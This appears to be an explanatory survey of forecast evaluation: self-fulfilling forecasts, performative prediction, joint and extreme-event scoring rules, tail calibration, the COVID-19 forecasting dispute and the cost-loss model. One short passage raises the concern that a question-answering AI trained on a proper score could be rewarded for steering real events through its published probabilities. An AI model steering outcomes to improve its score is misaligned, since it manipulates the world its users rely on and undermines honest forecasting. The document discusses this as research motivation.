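The incentive is much stronger when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose people back a crowdfunding campaign only if they expect it to succeed, so that when a popular website publishes a forecast of p, the campaign's chance of success becomes f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 50%.

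| Response | Forecast | Resulting probability | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.2461 |
| Outbreak | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.2455 |
| Campaign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Campaign | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Campaign | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

For the campaign, the honest forecast has the worst expected score. The website does best by declaring either success or failure certain, and is then wrong only one time in ten. Under the logarithmic score, such certainty is too risky, but the website still does better than the honest forecast by forecasting about 4%, which gives the campaign a 13% chance. Neither score is therefore proper once forecasts affect outcomes.

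Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For every strictly proper score, some responses have only one self-consistent forecast, and it does not earn the best expected score. If the response is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Under the Brier score, for example, the slope of the expected penalty at a self-consistent forecast p is f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the response. A forecaster can therefore improve the expected score by misreporting slightly, unless p is exactly 50% or small changes in the forecast do not affect the outcome's probability.

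The distortion is limited if the influence is weak. For the Brier score and a straight-line response, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is at most the steepness of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the outbreak example this is 0.6 × 0.045, or 2.7 points, which equals the gap in the table. If raising a forecast by 10 points changes the event's probability by 2 points, the gap can't exceed 0.2 × 50, or 10 points.

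For events with two outcomes, a score can be designed to make the gap arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the penalty for an error of a given size then varies enormously with the probability, so an error near 67% might cost a forecaster millions of dollars while an equally large one near 50% costs only cents. For events with three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

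One motive for their work was a proposal to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only answer questions. Training such a system to maximise a proper score could reward it for steering events, even though it only publishes probabilities.

### Stability, optimality and retraining

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended the problem to machine-learning models that make predictions about many people. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, for example, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from using it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data that result from its own use. In the outbreak example, the stable forecast is 0.5625 and the optimal one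 is 0.545.

The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) separates two ways of reducing loss. Learning means predicting better under current conditions, and steering means changing the conditions. If the crowdfunding website lowers its forecast from 50% to 0% while the campaign's chance of success is still 50%, its expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The lower forecast then reduces the campaign's chance to 10% and the expected loss to 0.10, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

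Developers often respond to changing data by retraining their models on the latest outcomes. If officials first forecast a 90% chance of an outbreak, outbreaks follow 36% of the time. They then change the forecast to 36%, which leads to outbreaks 68% of the time, and the next two rounds give 49% and 61%. Each forecast is 0.6 times as far from 56.25% as the previous one, so the forecasts converge to 56.25%.

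Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε is how strongly the model affects the data, β is how strongly changes in the data affect the slope of the loss, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Squared error for a single forecast has β = γ, so the condition requires the response to have a slope between −1 and 1.

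Retraining can converge on a bad forecast. The crowdfunding response has a slope of 0.8, so retraining leads the website to 50%, the forecast with the highest expected loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen more generally, even when there is only one stable model. If the response is a rising straight line, retraining converges whenever the slope is below 1, but once the slope exceeds 0.5, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is always 0% or 100%.

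Researchers disagree about whether to aim for low loss or stability. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes low loss as what the user of a model usually wants, and stability as a substitute that is easier to find and check. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability because a stable probability forecast is honest. Stability is the better goal for a published forecast, since readers of the crowdfunding site gain nothing when the site lowers its penalty by ruining the campaign.

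When the influence is stronger, retraining can fail to settle. In the Covid-19 example, where the government acts on any forecast above 50%, retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model by any method is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. No efficient method is known for finding one. The result concerns models with many parameters. For a single probability, anyone who can observe a continuous response can find a crossing by repeatedly halving an interval.

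In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this obstacle by choosing among several models at random. They use learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and prove that a random choice among the successive models these methods produce becomes stable whatever the response. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster could choose at random between forecasts of 49% and 51%. Many cases would then follow half of the time, and no single forecast would have had a noticeably lower squared error on those data.

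Stability is still a weak standard here, because always announcing 51% would score just as well and prevent every outbreak. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returns to the question of 1954 and shows a related limit. Forecasters can always find calibrated public predictions efficiently, without assuming continuity, but these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. The crowdfunding website's forecast of 50% is an example.

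### Election forecasts and turnout

Westwood and colleagues measured how election forecasts affect voting in a game with 1,171 people. Each participant received $15 and played five rounds. In every round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two teams and showed them a randomly chosen vote share and probability of winning. Voting cost $1, and participants gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

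People voted less when the forecast was more decisive. Moving the probability 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and moving it 40 points away reduced voting by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied only between 40% and 60%, so the game was a weaker test of it.

A separate experiment with 4,151 people suggests that probabilities matter more because they make a close race look like an easy win. When participants read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote, they expected 56.5% on average. When they read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning the same race, they expected a vote share of 64.6%.

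Because the researchers chose the forecasts at random, the game shows that the forecasts influenced people's decisions. It is less clear how large the effect is in real elections, where people also vote out of duty or habit. Westwood and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls, but exit polls leave much less doubt than a forecast does. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) found that postcards about how close the race was had no detectable effect on turnout in the 2010 elections for American state governors, although they couldn't know how many people read the postcards.

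Lower turnout changes the winner only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose 52% of eligible voters support one candidate, 48% support the opponent, and 60% of each group normally vote. The first candidate loses the lead if turnout falls by 4.7 points among their supporters alone, but keeps it if turnout falls equally on both sides. The game provided no evidence that the effect differed between teams that were ahead and teams that were behind. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because they were more prominent in media with liberal audiences. This is possible, but the experiments do not establish it.

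### Verifying a forecast that prevented its event

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its schools a score for each student's risk of dropping out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what the schools did. If a student with a high score graduated, the warning might have been a false alarm, or it might have led a teacher to help. An ordinary accuracy test counts both cases as errors, so a system whose warnings worked well would appear inaccurate.

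Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each action people might take. A central bank could forecast that house prices will rise by 8% if it keeps interest rates the same and by 3% if it raises them. These forecasts may influence the bank's decision. Each still has a fixed target if the forecasts affect prices only through that decision and no other factor influences both the decision and prices. If the bank raises rates, it can check the 3% forecast against the outcome. For Covid-19, some forecasters used horizons so short that new public health measures would hardly affect the outcome, but this doesn't help a government that needs an early warning.

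The forecast for the action not taken is never tested, and forecasters can exploit this. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the decision maker chooses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, but reports the second honestly, gets the second one chosen and has an expected penalty of 0.19.

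One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, which removes the reason to recommend the worse action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, so that none of them gains by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict. A third option is to choose the action partly at random and give more weight to scores for rarely chosen actions, so that the score for an action taken one time in ten would count ten times as much. This tests every forecast eventually, but the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse, which would be hard to defend in a pandemic.

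Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the part of the score that rewards predictability. If a forecaster gave probability q to an event in n comparable cases where people took the same action, and the event happened in a share s of them, the penalty is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in s. If the forecast was 30% and the event happened in 8 of 20 cases, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.0126, or slightly below zero, so chance could easily explain the difference between 30% and the observed 40%. On average, the penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the resulting probability, even if the forecast influenced the event. But calculating it requires at least two comparable cases for each action taken, and a pandemic may provide only one.

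## Verifying joint forecasts and forecasts of extreme events

Forecasters know how to score a forecast of one quantity, but many decisions depend on several quantities together or on rare events. Pinson named both as pressing problems in verification. Joint forecasts, which cover several places, times or variables at once, can go wrong in more ways than separate forecasts. Extreme events provide few outcomes to check forecasts against, and people often ask about the forecast only after a disaster.

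### Correct separately, wrong together

Suppose a grid operator relies on two wind farms. Tomorrow's output at each farm has a normal distribution with a mean of 50 megawatts (MW) and a standard deviation of 10 MW. The same weather reaches both farms, so their outputs have a correlation of 0.8. A forecaster gives the correct distribution for each farm but treats the two as independent. PIT histograms and CRPS values computed for each farm separately cannot reveal this mistake, because each farm's forecast is correct.

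The mistake shows up in the combined output, which has a standard deviation of 19 MW rather than the 14 MW the forecast implies. If the operator needs at least 70 MW, the chance of a shortfall is 5.7%, more than three times the 1.7% the forecast implies. Dependence over time matters too. A forecaster who gets the probabilities for each hour right but treats the hours as independent can badly underestimate the chance of a whole day without wind.

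### The energy score and the variogram score

The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the list of outcomes, X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast F, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. With two farms, every draw is a point on a plane. Like the CRPS, the energy score is strictly proper.

The variogram score compares the differences between pairs of quantities:

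VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The sum runs over all pairs, the weights w let the user emphasise some pairs, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. The outputs of the two farms differ by 5.0 MW on average, but would differ by 11.3 MW if they were independent, so this score penalises the forecaster's mistake heavily. It isn't strictly proper, though, because forecasting both outputs too high by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them. The table gives expected scores for the example (lower is better), with p = 1, a weight of 1 and the pair counted once.

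| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.43 | 14.5 |
| Farms treated as independent | 8.68 | 53.4 |
| Correct correlation, both farms 20 MW too high | 22.0 | 14.5 |

Treating the farms as independent raises the energy score by only 3%. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, found similarly small changes in simulations and concluded that the score distinguishes poorly between different kinds of dependence. According to Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, this made many researchers and practitioners wary of the score.

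Ziel and Berk repeated the simulations and got the same percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by about 5% and the variogram score by about 25%. But they argue that percentages are the wrong measure, because adding 100 to every score would make them tiny without changing which forecast scores better. The gap between two forecasts' scores should instead be judged against its random variation from one occasion to the next, as the Diebold–Mariano test does.

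On that test, the energy score did well. With 512 forecasts and a true correlation of zero, its test statistic was about 4 or more, which is overwhelming evidence, when the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The variogram score reached that level only when the forecast correlation was at least 0.6 or at most −0.5. It is more sensitive when the true correlation is high and positive, as in the wind example. If the farms' true correlation were −0.8 instead, treating them as independent would raise the variogram score by only 11%.

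So the energy score can detect wrong dependence, but perhaps less easily in practice than in these simulations. Ziel and Berk used 16,384 draws to represent each forecast. A weather service may have about 50, which makes the estimated score noisier. Results also depend on the test data. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander and Coulon (2021) simulated data modelled on real commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, and found that the variogram score with p = 0.5 distinguished between forecasts better than the energy score did. The two scores miss different faults, so it makes sense to report both.

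Another approach scores the dependence separately. A copula describes how quantities depend on one another after each is converted to its PIT value, which removes the separate distributions. Ziel and Berk propose multiplying the average CRPS of the separate forecasts by an energy score for the copula. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, this product rose by 12% instead of 5%, but the plain energy score still gave larger test statistics. The copula score also requires the true distribution of each quantity, which is unknown in practice. If the forecaster's own distributions are used instead, a forecast that is too wide can score better than the correct one, because its PIT values bunch in the middle. Ziel and Berk avoid this by replacing the PIT values with their ranks over the whole test period.

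### Why calibration has no single extension

PIT values depend on how much forecast probability lies at or below the outcome, but "below" has no obvious meaning when the forecast covers the output of two farms. An outcome of 60 MW at the first farm and 40 MW at the second is neither above nor below an outcome of 40 MW at the first and 60 MW at the second. Forecasters therefore usually reduce each joint outcome to one number, such as the total output, and check the calibration of that number.

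The result depends on which number they choose. In the wind example, the forecast that treats the farms as independent gives a flat histogram for either farm alone. For the total it gives a U shape, because the forecast is too narrow. For the difference between the farms it gives a hump, because the true standard deviation is 6 MW and the forecast implies 14 MW. The same forecast is therefore calibrated, overconfident or underconfident depending on the quantity checked. Theory alone cannot settle which quantity to check, because that depends on how the forecast will be used. A grid operator should check the total, while a trader who buys from one farm and sells to the other's customers should check the difference.

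### Scores for whole paths

*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores a forecast of several series over time as a single path. It uses the path's signature, a mathematical summary that records the order and size of changes. For two wind farms, the signature distinguishes a day when the wind picks up first at the western farm from one when it picks up first at the eastern farm, even if each farm ends both days at the same level. A kernel measures how similar two signatures are, and the score compares the similarity between forecast and actual paths with the similarity within each set.

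Redhead and colleagues tested the signature score on simulated series that depended on one another and on their own past. A forecast that ignored dependence over time had, to two decimal places, the same CRPS, energy score and variogram score as the true distribution, but its signature score was 6% worse. Ignoring the dependence between series worsened the energy score by 2%, the variogram score by 7% and the signature score by 8%.

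These are again percentages, the measure that Ziel and Berk criticised. Over five runs, the signature score's standard deviation was 5% to 6%, about as large as the increases, whereas the energy score's was 1%. The older scores also didn't capture the dependence over time because Redhead and colleagues averaged them across time steps. An energy score for the whole path is strictly proper, so it could in principle detect that dependence. The signature score is a promising way to compare paths, but these results don't establish that it detects bad forecasts more reliably than the older scores.

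### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a dangerous storm occurs on 1% of days. One forecaster announces a 1% chance every day and another announces 90%. Their average Brier scores depend on which days count:

| Forecaster | Storm days | Other days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Anyone who examines only the storms will conclude that the second forecaster is highly skilled, even though that forecaster has no information about which days are dangerous and raises a false alarm on 99 days out of 100.

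Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public usually judges forecasts this way. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. Forecasters face a dilemma because, after a disaster, exaggerated probabilities will look better than honest ones.

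The problem also affects forecasts of a quantity. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a perfect forecaster knew everything knowable about each outcome, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each perfect forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's average absolute error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. The extremist also did better on those cases under a proper score, the CRPS, with 0.79 against 0.96.

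Selecting cases by their outcome changes which forecast scores best. If only storm days count, a forecaster does best by always reporting a 100% chance of a storm. Giving storm days extra weight has a similar but milder effect. If each storm day counts 99 times as much as any other day, a forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 50%.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting cases into groups by outcome also misleads, even if the evaluator keeps all of them. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's forecasts for cases with the same outcome average one third of that outcome. The forecasts therefore seem too low when outcomes are high and too high when outcomes are low, although nobody could improve on them. Evaluators can safely sort by forecast instead, for example by taking all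 the days on which a forecaster gave at least a 50% chance of a storm and counting how many storms followed.

The dilemma is weaker when events are easier to predict. In versions of the simulation where the perfect forecaster could predict outcomes closely, that forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Since the CRPS covers every threshold, someone who cares about heavy rain can keep all the days but count only the high thresholds, or give them more weight:

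twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The threshold-weighted CRPS uses a weight w(z) to set how much each threshold z counts. If w(z) is 1 above 50 mm and 0 below, the score ignores whether a forecast distinguished drizzle from a dry day, but it still penalises a forecast that gave a high chance of more than 50 mm on a day when only 5 mm fell. The score remains proper because the weight depends on z, not on the outcome. The logarithmic score has a similar version, which uses the forecast density if the outcome is above the threshold and the total forecast probability of staying below the threshold if it is not.

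In the simulation, a threshold-weighted CRPS for the highest 5% of outcomes again ranked the extremist last, with a score of 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. But a forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution scored 0.019, almost the same as the perfect forecaster. On most days, both give extreme outcomes such a small probability that their penalties are nearly equal.

Weighting a score doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal distribution with a wrong one that had fatter tails, choosing sample sizes so that about five outcomes would fall in the tail of interest. For tails far from the centre, one-sided tests with the ordinary logarithmic score detected the wrong forecast much more often than tests with weighted scores. This is because, when one of two distributions is correct, the most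 powerful test compares the densities they gave to all the outcomes, as the logarithmic score does. A weighted score discards part of this evidence. Weighted scores are therefore useful when forecasters care more about some errors than others, but they shouldn't be expected to reduce the amount of data needed.

Redhead and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole paths. Their censored score replaces ordinary paths with a single reference path, so differences between forecasts of ordinary conditions no longer count. In a test with exchange rates, a version designed around investment returns picked the most useful model in 16 of 20 trials, while the CRPS, energy score and variogram score never did. But for forecasts of cloud computing load, both the variogram score and the censored score picked the most useful model every time.

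### Extreme Weather Bench

Weather forecasters often study individual disasters, which exposes them to the dilemma. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the problem in *Extreme Weather Bench* by adding "marginal" events to a collection of disasters from 2020 to 2024. The benchmark covers heat waves, severe freezes, outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring floods). The marginal events include periods of at least five days with unremarkable temperatures over a large region, and days in North America with no reported tornadoes and fewer than ten reports of hail.

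Where possible, the benchmark compares forecasts with weather station data and storm reports rather than with reconstructions of past weather. It also measures errors that matter to people. For heat waves, these include the error in the highest overnight minimum temperature, because hot nights prevent people from cooling down. For cyclones, they include errors in where and when the storm reaches land.

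McGovern and colleagues compared several AI models with HRES, the European Centre's physics-based forecast. The results were mixed:

- **Heat.** In the heat wave that hit the Pacific Northwest in 2021, only the Centre's own AI model, AIFS, beat HRES on the peak temperature at every horizon. No AI model beat HRES on the highest overnight minimum. All of them beat it on the marginal temperature events.
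- **Thunderstorms.** On outbreak days, the AI models generally matched the affected area better and had fewer false alarms. On marginal days, they generally predicted too much severe weather.
- **Atmospheric rivers.** The AI models were nearly always better at forecasting the area of the moist band. They located its landfall better in North America, but had trouble in Europe and Australia.
- **Cyclones.** The AI models mostly had smaller errors in central pressure at landfall in the Western Hemisphere. In the Eastern Hemisphere, their errors in wind speed were uniformly larger than those of HRES.

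The thunderstorm results show why marginal events are useful, since the outbreak days alone would have hidden the exaggeration. But adding them doesn't fully solve the dilemma. In the storm example, if an evaluator gives equal weight to storm days and other days, the worse forecaster, who always says 90%, still wins with a score of 0.41, against 0.49 for the one who always says 1%. The evaluator has to weight each group by how often it occurs. The benchmark also has no marginal events for cyclones or atmospheric rivers, and includes only cyclones that reached land, so a model that wrongly forecasts landfall for other cyclones receives no penalty. So far the benchmark tests only point forecasts, though McGovern and colleagues plan to add probabilistic ones.

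### What no score can detect

Even with plenty of data, proper scores cannot reliably detect errors in a forecast's far tail, where the most extreme outcomes lie. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, for any proper score and almost any true distribution, a forecast can have a completely wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

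Their proof mixes the true distribution G with a small share λ of a distribution F that has a heavier tail. Because the score is proper, the mixture's expected score is worse than the true distribution's by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × a constant,

where the constant is how much worse G would score than F if F were true. As λ shrinks, so does the difference. But however small λ is, F eventually dominates the probabilities of very large outcomes.

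For example, suppose the chance of more than x mm of rain in a day is e^(−x/10). A rival forecast gives 99.9% weight to this distribution and 0.1% to one in which the chance is 1/(1 + x/10)². The correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 5 mm, and the rival's is worse by less than a millionth of a millimetre. Yet the rival implies more than 200 mm in a day about once in 1,200 years, when the true rate is once in 1.3 million years. The difference would matter greatly to an engineer designing a dam, but no realistic record of scores would reveal it. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together does not solve the problem.

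Reporting only a property of the tail doesn't solve the problem either. The tail index measures how quickly the probabilities of ever larger outcomes fall. Any mixture of a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed distribution has the heavy-tailed distribution's index, even if that distribution makes up only a billionth of the mixture. A valid score would have to give the better expected score to the light tail's index when the heavy-tailed share is zero, and to the heavy tail's index as soon as the share is above zero. But expected scores change gradually with the share, so they can't switch like this. Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that, under mild conditions, no finite set of well-behaved elicitable summaries is enough to recover such a property, whereas two are enough for the variance.

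These results concern the limit, but most users care about less extreme quantities. A 99.9% quantile is elicitable, and expected shortfall can be elicited together with a quantile. The difficulty is then having enough data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score. With daily data, outcomes exceed a correct 99.9% quantile about ten times in 27 years.

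### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration in the tail directly, in two parts. The first part checks how often outcomes exceed a high threshold. If a forecaster's daily probabilities of more than 15 mm of rain add up to 4 over a year, and it happens on 8 days, the ratio is 2 and the forecasts gave heavy rain too little probability. The second part checks how far outcomes exceed the threshold. If the forecaster gave a 20% chance of more than 15 mm and a 5% chance of more than 25 mm, the forecast chance of more than 25 mm, given that rain exceeds 15 mm, is 5/20, or 25%. If exactly 25 mm falls, the PIT value for the excess is 0.75. Over many heavy-rain days, a histogram of these values should be flat.

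A forecast is tail calibrated if, as the threshold rises, the ratio approaches 1 and the histogram becomes flat. Both conditions are necessary because a forecaster could describe the size of excesses perfectly while making all of them ten times too likely, or get their frequency right on average while giving them a high probability on the wrong days.

Allen and colleagues checked tail calibration in 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018. They statistically corrected the European Centre's ensemble with either a logistic distribution or an extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but the calibration check showed a fault that the CRPS did not reveal, which was that its tails were much too light. The extreme value version was close to tail calibrated.

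The evidence for that version is less clear than the evidence against the logistic one. At 10 mm, a test of the size of excesses still gave it a p-value of 0.01, and at 15 mm a test of their frequency gave 0.04. But these tests assume that all the observations are independent, and one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so the true p-values are probably higher. Also, 15 mm is only about the 99.5th percentile of the rainfall data, so a forecaster who wants to draw conclusions about 150 mm still has to assume that the pattern continues.

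A forecaster can achieve tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, by always issuing the long-run distribution, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecast is informative. Allen and colleagues suggest checking tail calibration separately under different conditions, such as high and low air pressure, and preferring forecasts that remain calibrated under more of them. This method can't rank the forecasts if they all fail.

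### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

In 2020, the International Journal of Forecasting hosted an exchange about pandemics that raised many of these problems. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. One of their examples was a forecast of more than 23,000 deaths in the US state of Georgia within a month of its reopening, compared with an actual total of 896.

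A list of spectacular failures is open to a version of the forecaster's dilemma, because someone chose the cases after seeing the outcomes. Cripps, Tanner and colleagues provided stronger evidence by systematically testing a prominent American model. Its 95% intervals for the next day's deaths in each state missed the actual number up to 70% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argued in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* that a single number is the wrong kind of forecast for a pandemic. A quantity is fat-tailed if rare, enormous values dominate its average. The sizes of epidemics tend to be fat-tailed because infections multiply. Taleb and his co-authors therefore concluded that inaccurate point forecasts were no reason to play down the risk, and that policy should depend on the rare, extreme outcomes.

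An invented example shows how a point forecast misleads. Suppose every outbreak kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than x thousand is x^(−1.1). The median is 1,900 deaths, but the mean is 11,000. A forecaster who correctly reports the mean will be too high 93% of the time and will look like an alarmist. Past data help little in estimating the mean, because the largest of 100 recorded outbreaks typically kills about 92,000 people, but larger outbreaks contribute 64% of the mean. If the 1.1 were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite.

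Cirillo and Taleb estimated from 72 major epidemics over 2,500 years that the tail exponent for real epidemics is below 1, so the mean death toll is finite only because the world's population is limited. Ioannidis and his co-authors objected that these were the most famous outbreaks, and that a vast number of small ones had left no record. Taleb's side replied that small outbreaks are irrelevant to the shape of the tail. Both points are sound, but they concern different questions. Adding a million small outbreaks to the record would not change the estimate of how far a large epidemic's death toll might exceed 100,000. It would greatly reduce the estimated chance that a newly discovered outbreak becomes large. That chance mattered most in the first weeks of 2020, and much less once the virus was spreading on several continents.

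Both sides agreed that forecasters should issue predictive distributions instead of single numbers. Ioannidis and his co-authors wanted forecasters to keep checking those distributions against outcomes, and to consider extreme harms from lockdowns as well as from the virus. Taleb and his co-authors thought that a risk of ruin justified early precautions even without a reliable forecast. Checking forecasts against outcomes would have shown within days that the intervals for next-day deaths were too narrow, but it could not have shown whether a forecaster gave the right probability to a pandemic that kills 100 million people.

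## Whether a more accurate forecast leads to better decisions

In the dispute over COVID-19 forecasts, one side mainly wanted probabilities that agree with outcomes, and the other cared more about whether governments avoid ruin. *What is a good forecast* (Murphy, 1993) separates these aims. A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps someone make a better decision.

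A forecast can be good in one of these ways and bad in another. Suppose an overconfident forecaster sincerely gives rain a 90% chance on days when it rains 70% of the time. These forecasts are consistent with the forecaster's beliefs, but their expected Brier score is 0.25, and an editor who changed every 90% to 70% would lower it to 0.21. A forecast can also have high quality but little value. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara, which is nearly always right but rarely changes anyone's plans.

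It is less obvious that the more accurate of two forecasts can be worse for someone who acts on it.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have long used the cost-loss model to study whether more accurate forecasts lead to better decisions. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to the early twentieth century. A user can pay C for protection against an event or risk losing L if it happens. If the event has probability p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so the user should pay for protection when p is greater than C/L.

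Suppose a builder can cover a site for €20, and heavy rain on an uncovered site does €100 of damage. The builder should cover the site when the chance of heavy rain exceeds 0.2. Cloudy and clear mornings are equally common. The chance of heavy rain is 0.3 after a cloudy morning and 0.1 after a clear one. The table compares four forecasts, for this builder and for a neighbour whose cover costs €40.

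| Forecast | Cloudy | Clear | Brier score | Builder's average daily cost | Neighbour's average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.156 | €20 | €20 |
| Forecaster B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.170 | €15 | €25 |
| Correct | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.150 | €15 | €20 |
| Always 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.160 | €20 | €20 |

A has a better Brier score than B because its forecast of 0.19 is closer to 0.3 than B's 0.5 is. But 0.19 is just below the builder's threshold, so a builder who follows A never covers the site and pays as much as someone with no forecast. B's exaggeration of the risk doesn't harm the builder, because 0.5 and 0.3 lead to the same action, but it does harm the neighbour, who pays €40 on cloudy days to avoid an average loss of €30.

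The builder could get more value from A by keeping records. After enough days, they would notice that heavy rain follows a forecast of 0.19 about 30% of the time, and could treat 0.19 as 0.3. Richardson recommends correcting unreliable probabilities in this way. The value of a forecast therefore depends both on its information and on whether users act on its probabilities without correcting them.

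### Why one score cannot represent every user

A user with €100 at stake pays less with B if their ratio of cost to loss is between 0.19 and 0.3, and less with A if it is between 0.3 and 0.5. Outside these ranges, both forecasts lead to the same actions. The Brier score gives equal weight to every ratio from 0 to 1, so A scores better because its advantage is larger and covers a wider range.

Real users are not spread evenly over these ratios. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. A score that gives as much weight to a ratio of 0.9 as to one of 0.05 can badly understate what a forecast is worth to users with low ratios.

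Richardson found an example in the European Centre's ensemble forecasts for the winter of 2001–02. Five days ahead, the forecast probabilities of more than 20 mm of rain in a day had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 0 means no better than the long-run frequency and 1 means perfect. Yet some users with low ratios could have made about 60% of the savings possible with perfect forecasts. For comparison, following B gives the builder 31% of the possible savings, since a perfect forecast would reduce the daily cost from €20 to €4.

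The choice of score can also affect how a weather service spends its money. The Brier score improves little beyond 30 to 50 simulations, but Richardson found potential benefits from running several hundred for rare events and users with low cost-loss ratios.

### When one forecast is better for everyone

According to Murphy, studies had shown that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value to users is nonlinear. A forecast with a better score may even be less valuable if quality is treated as having only one aspect. But some forecasts are better than others for every user.

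In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one forecast is at least as useful as another for every decision, assuming users know how to interpret each forecast. This holds if and only if someone could reproduce the second forecast from the first by discarding information or adding random noise. A and B are equally good by this standard because both distinguish cloudy days from clear ones. Both are better than a constant forecast of 0.2, which discards that distinction.

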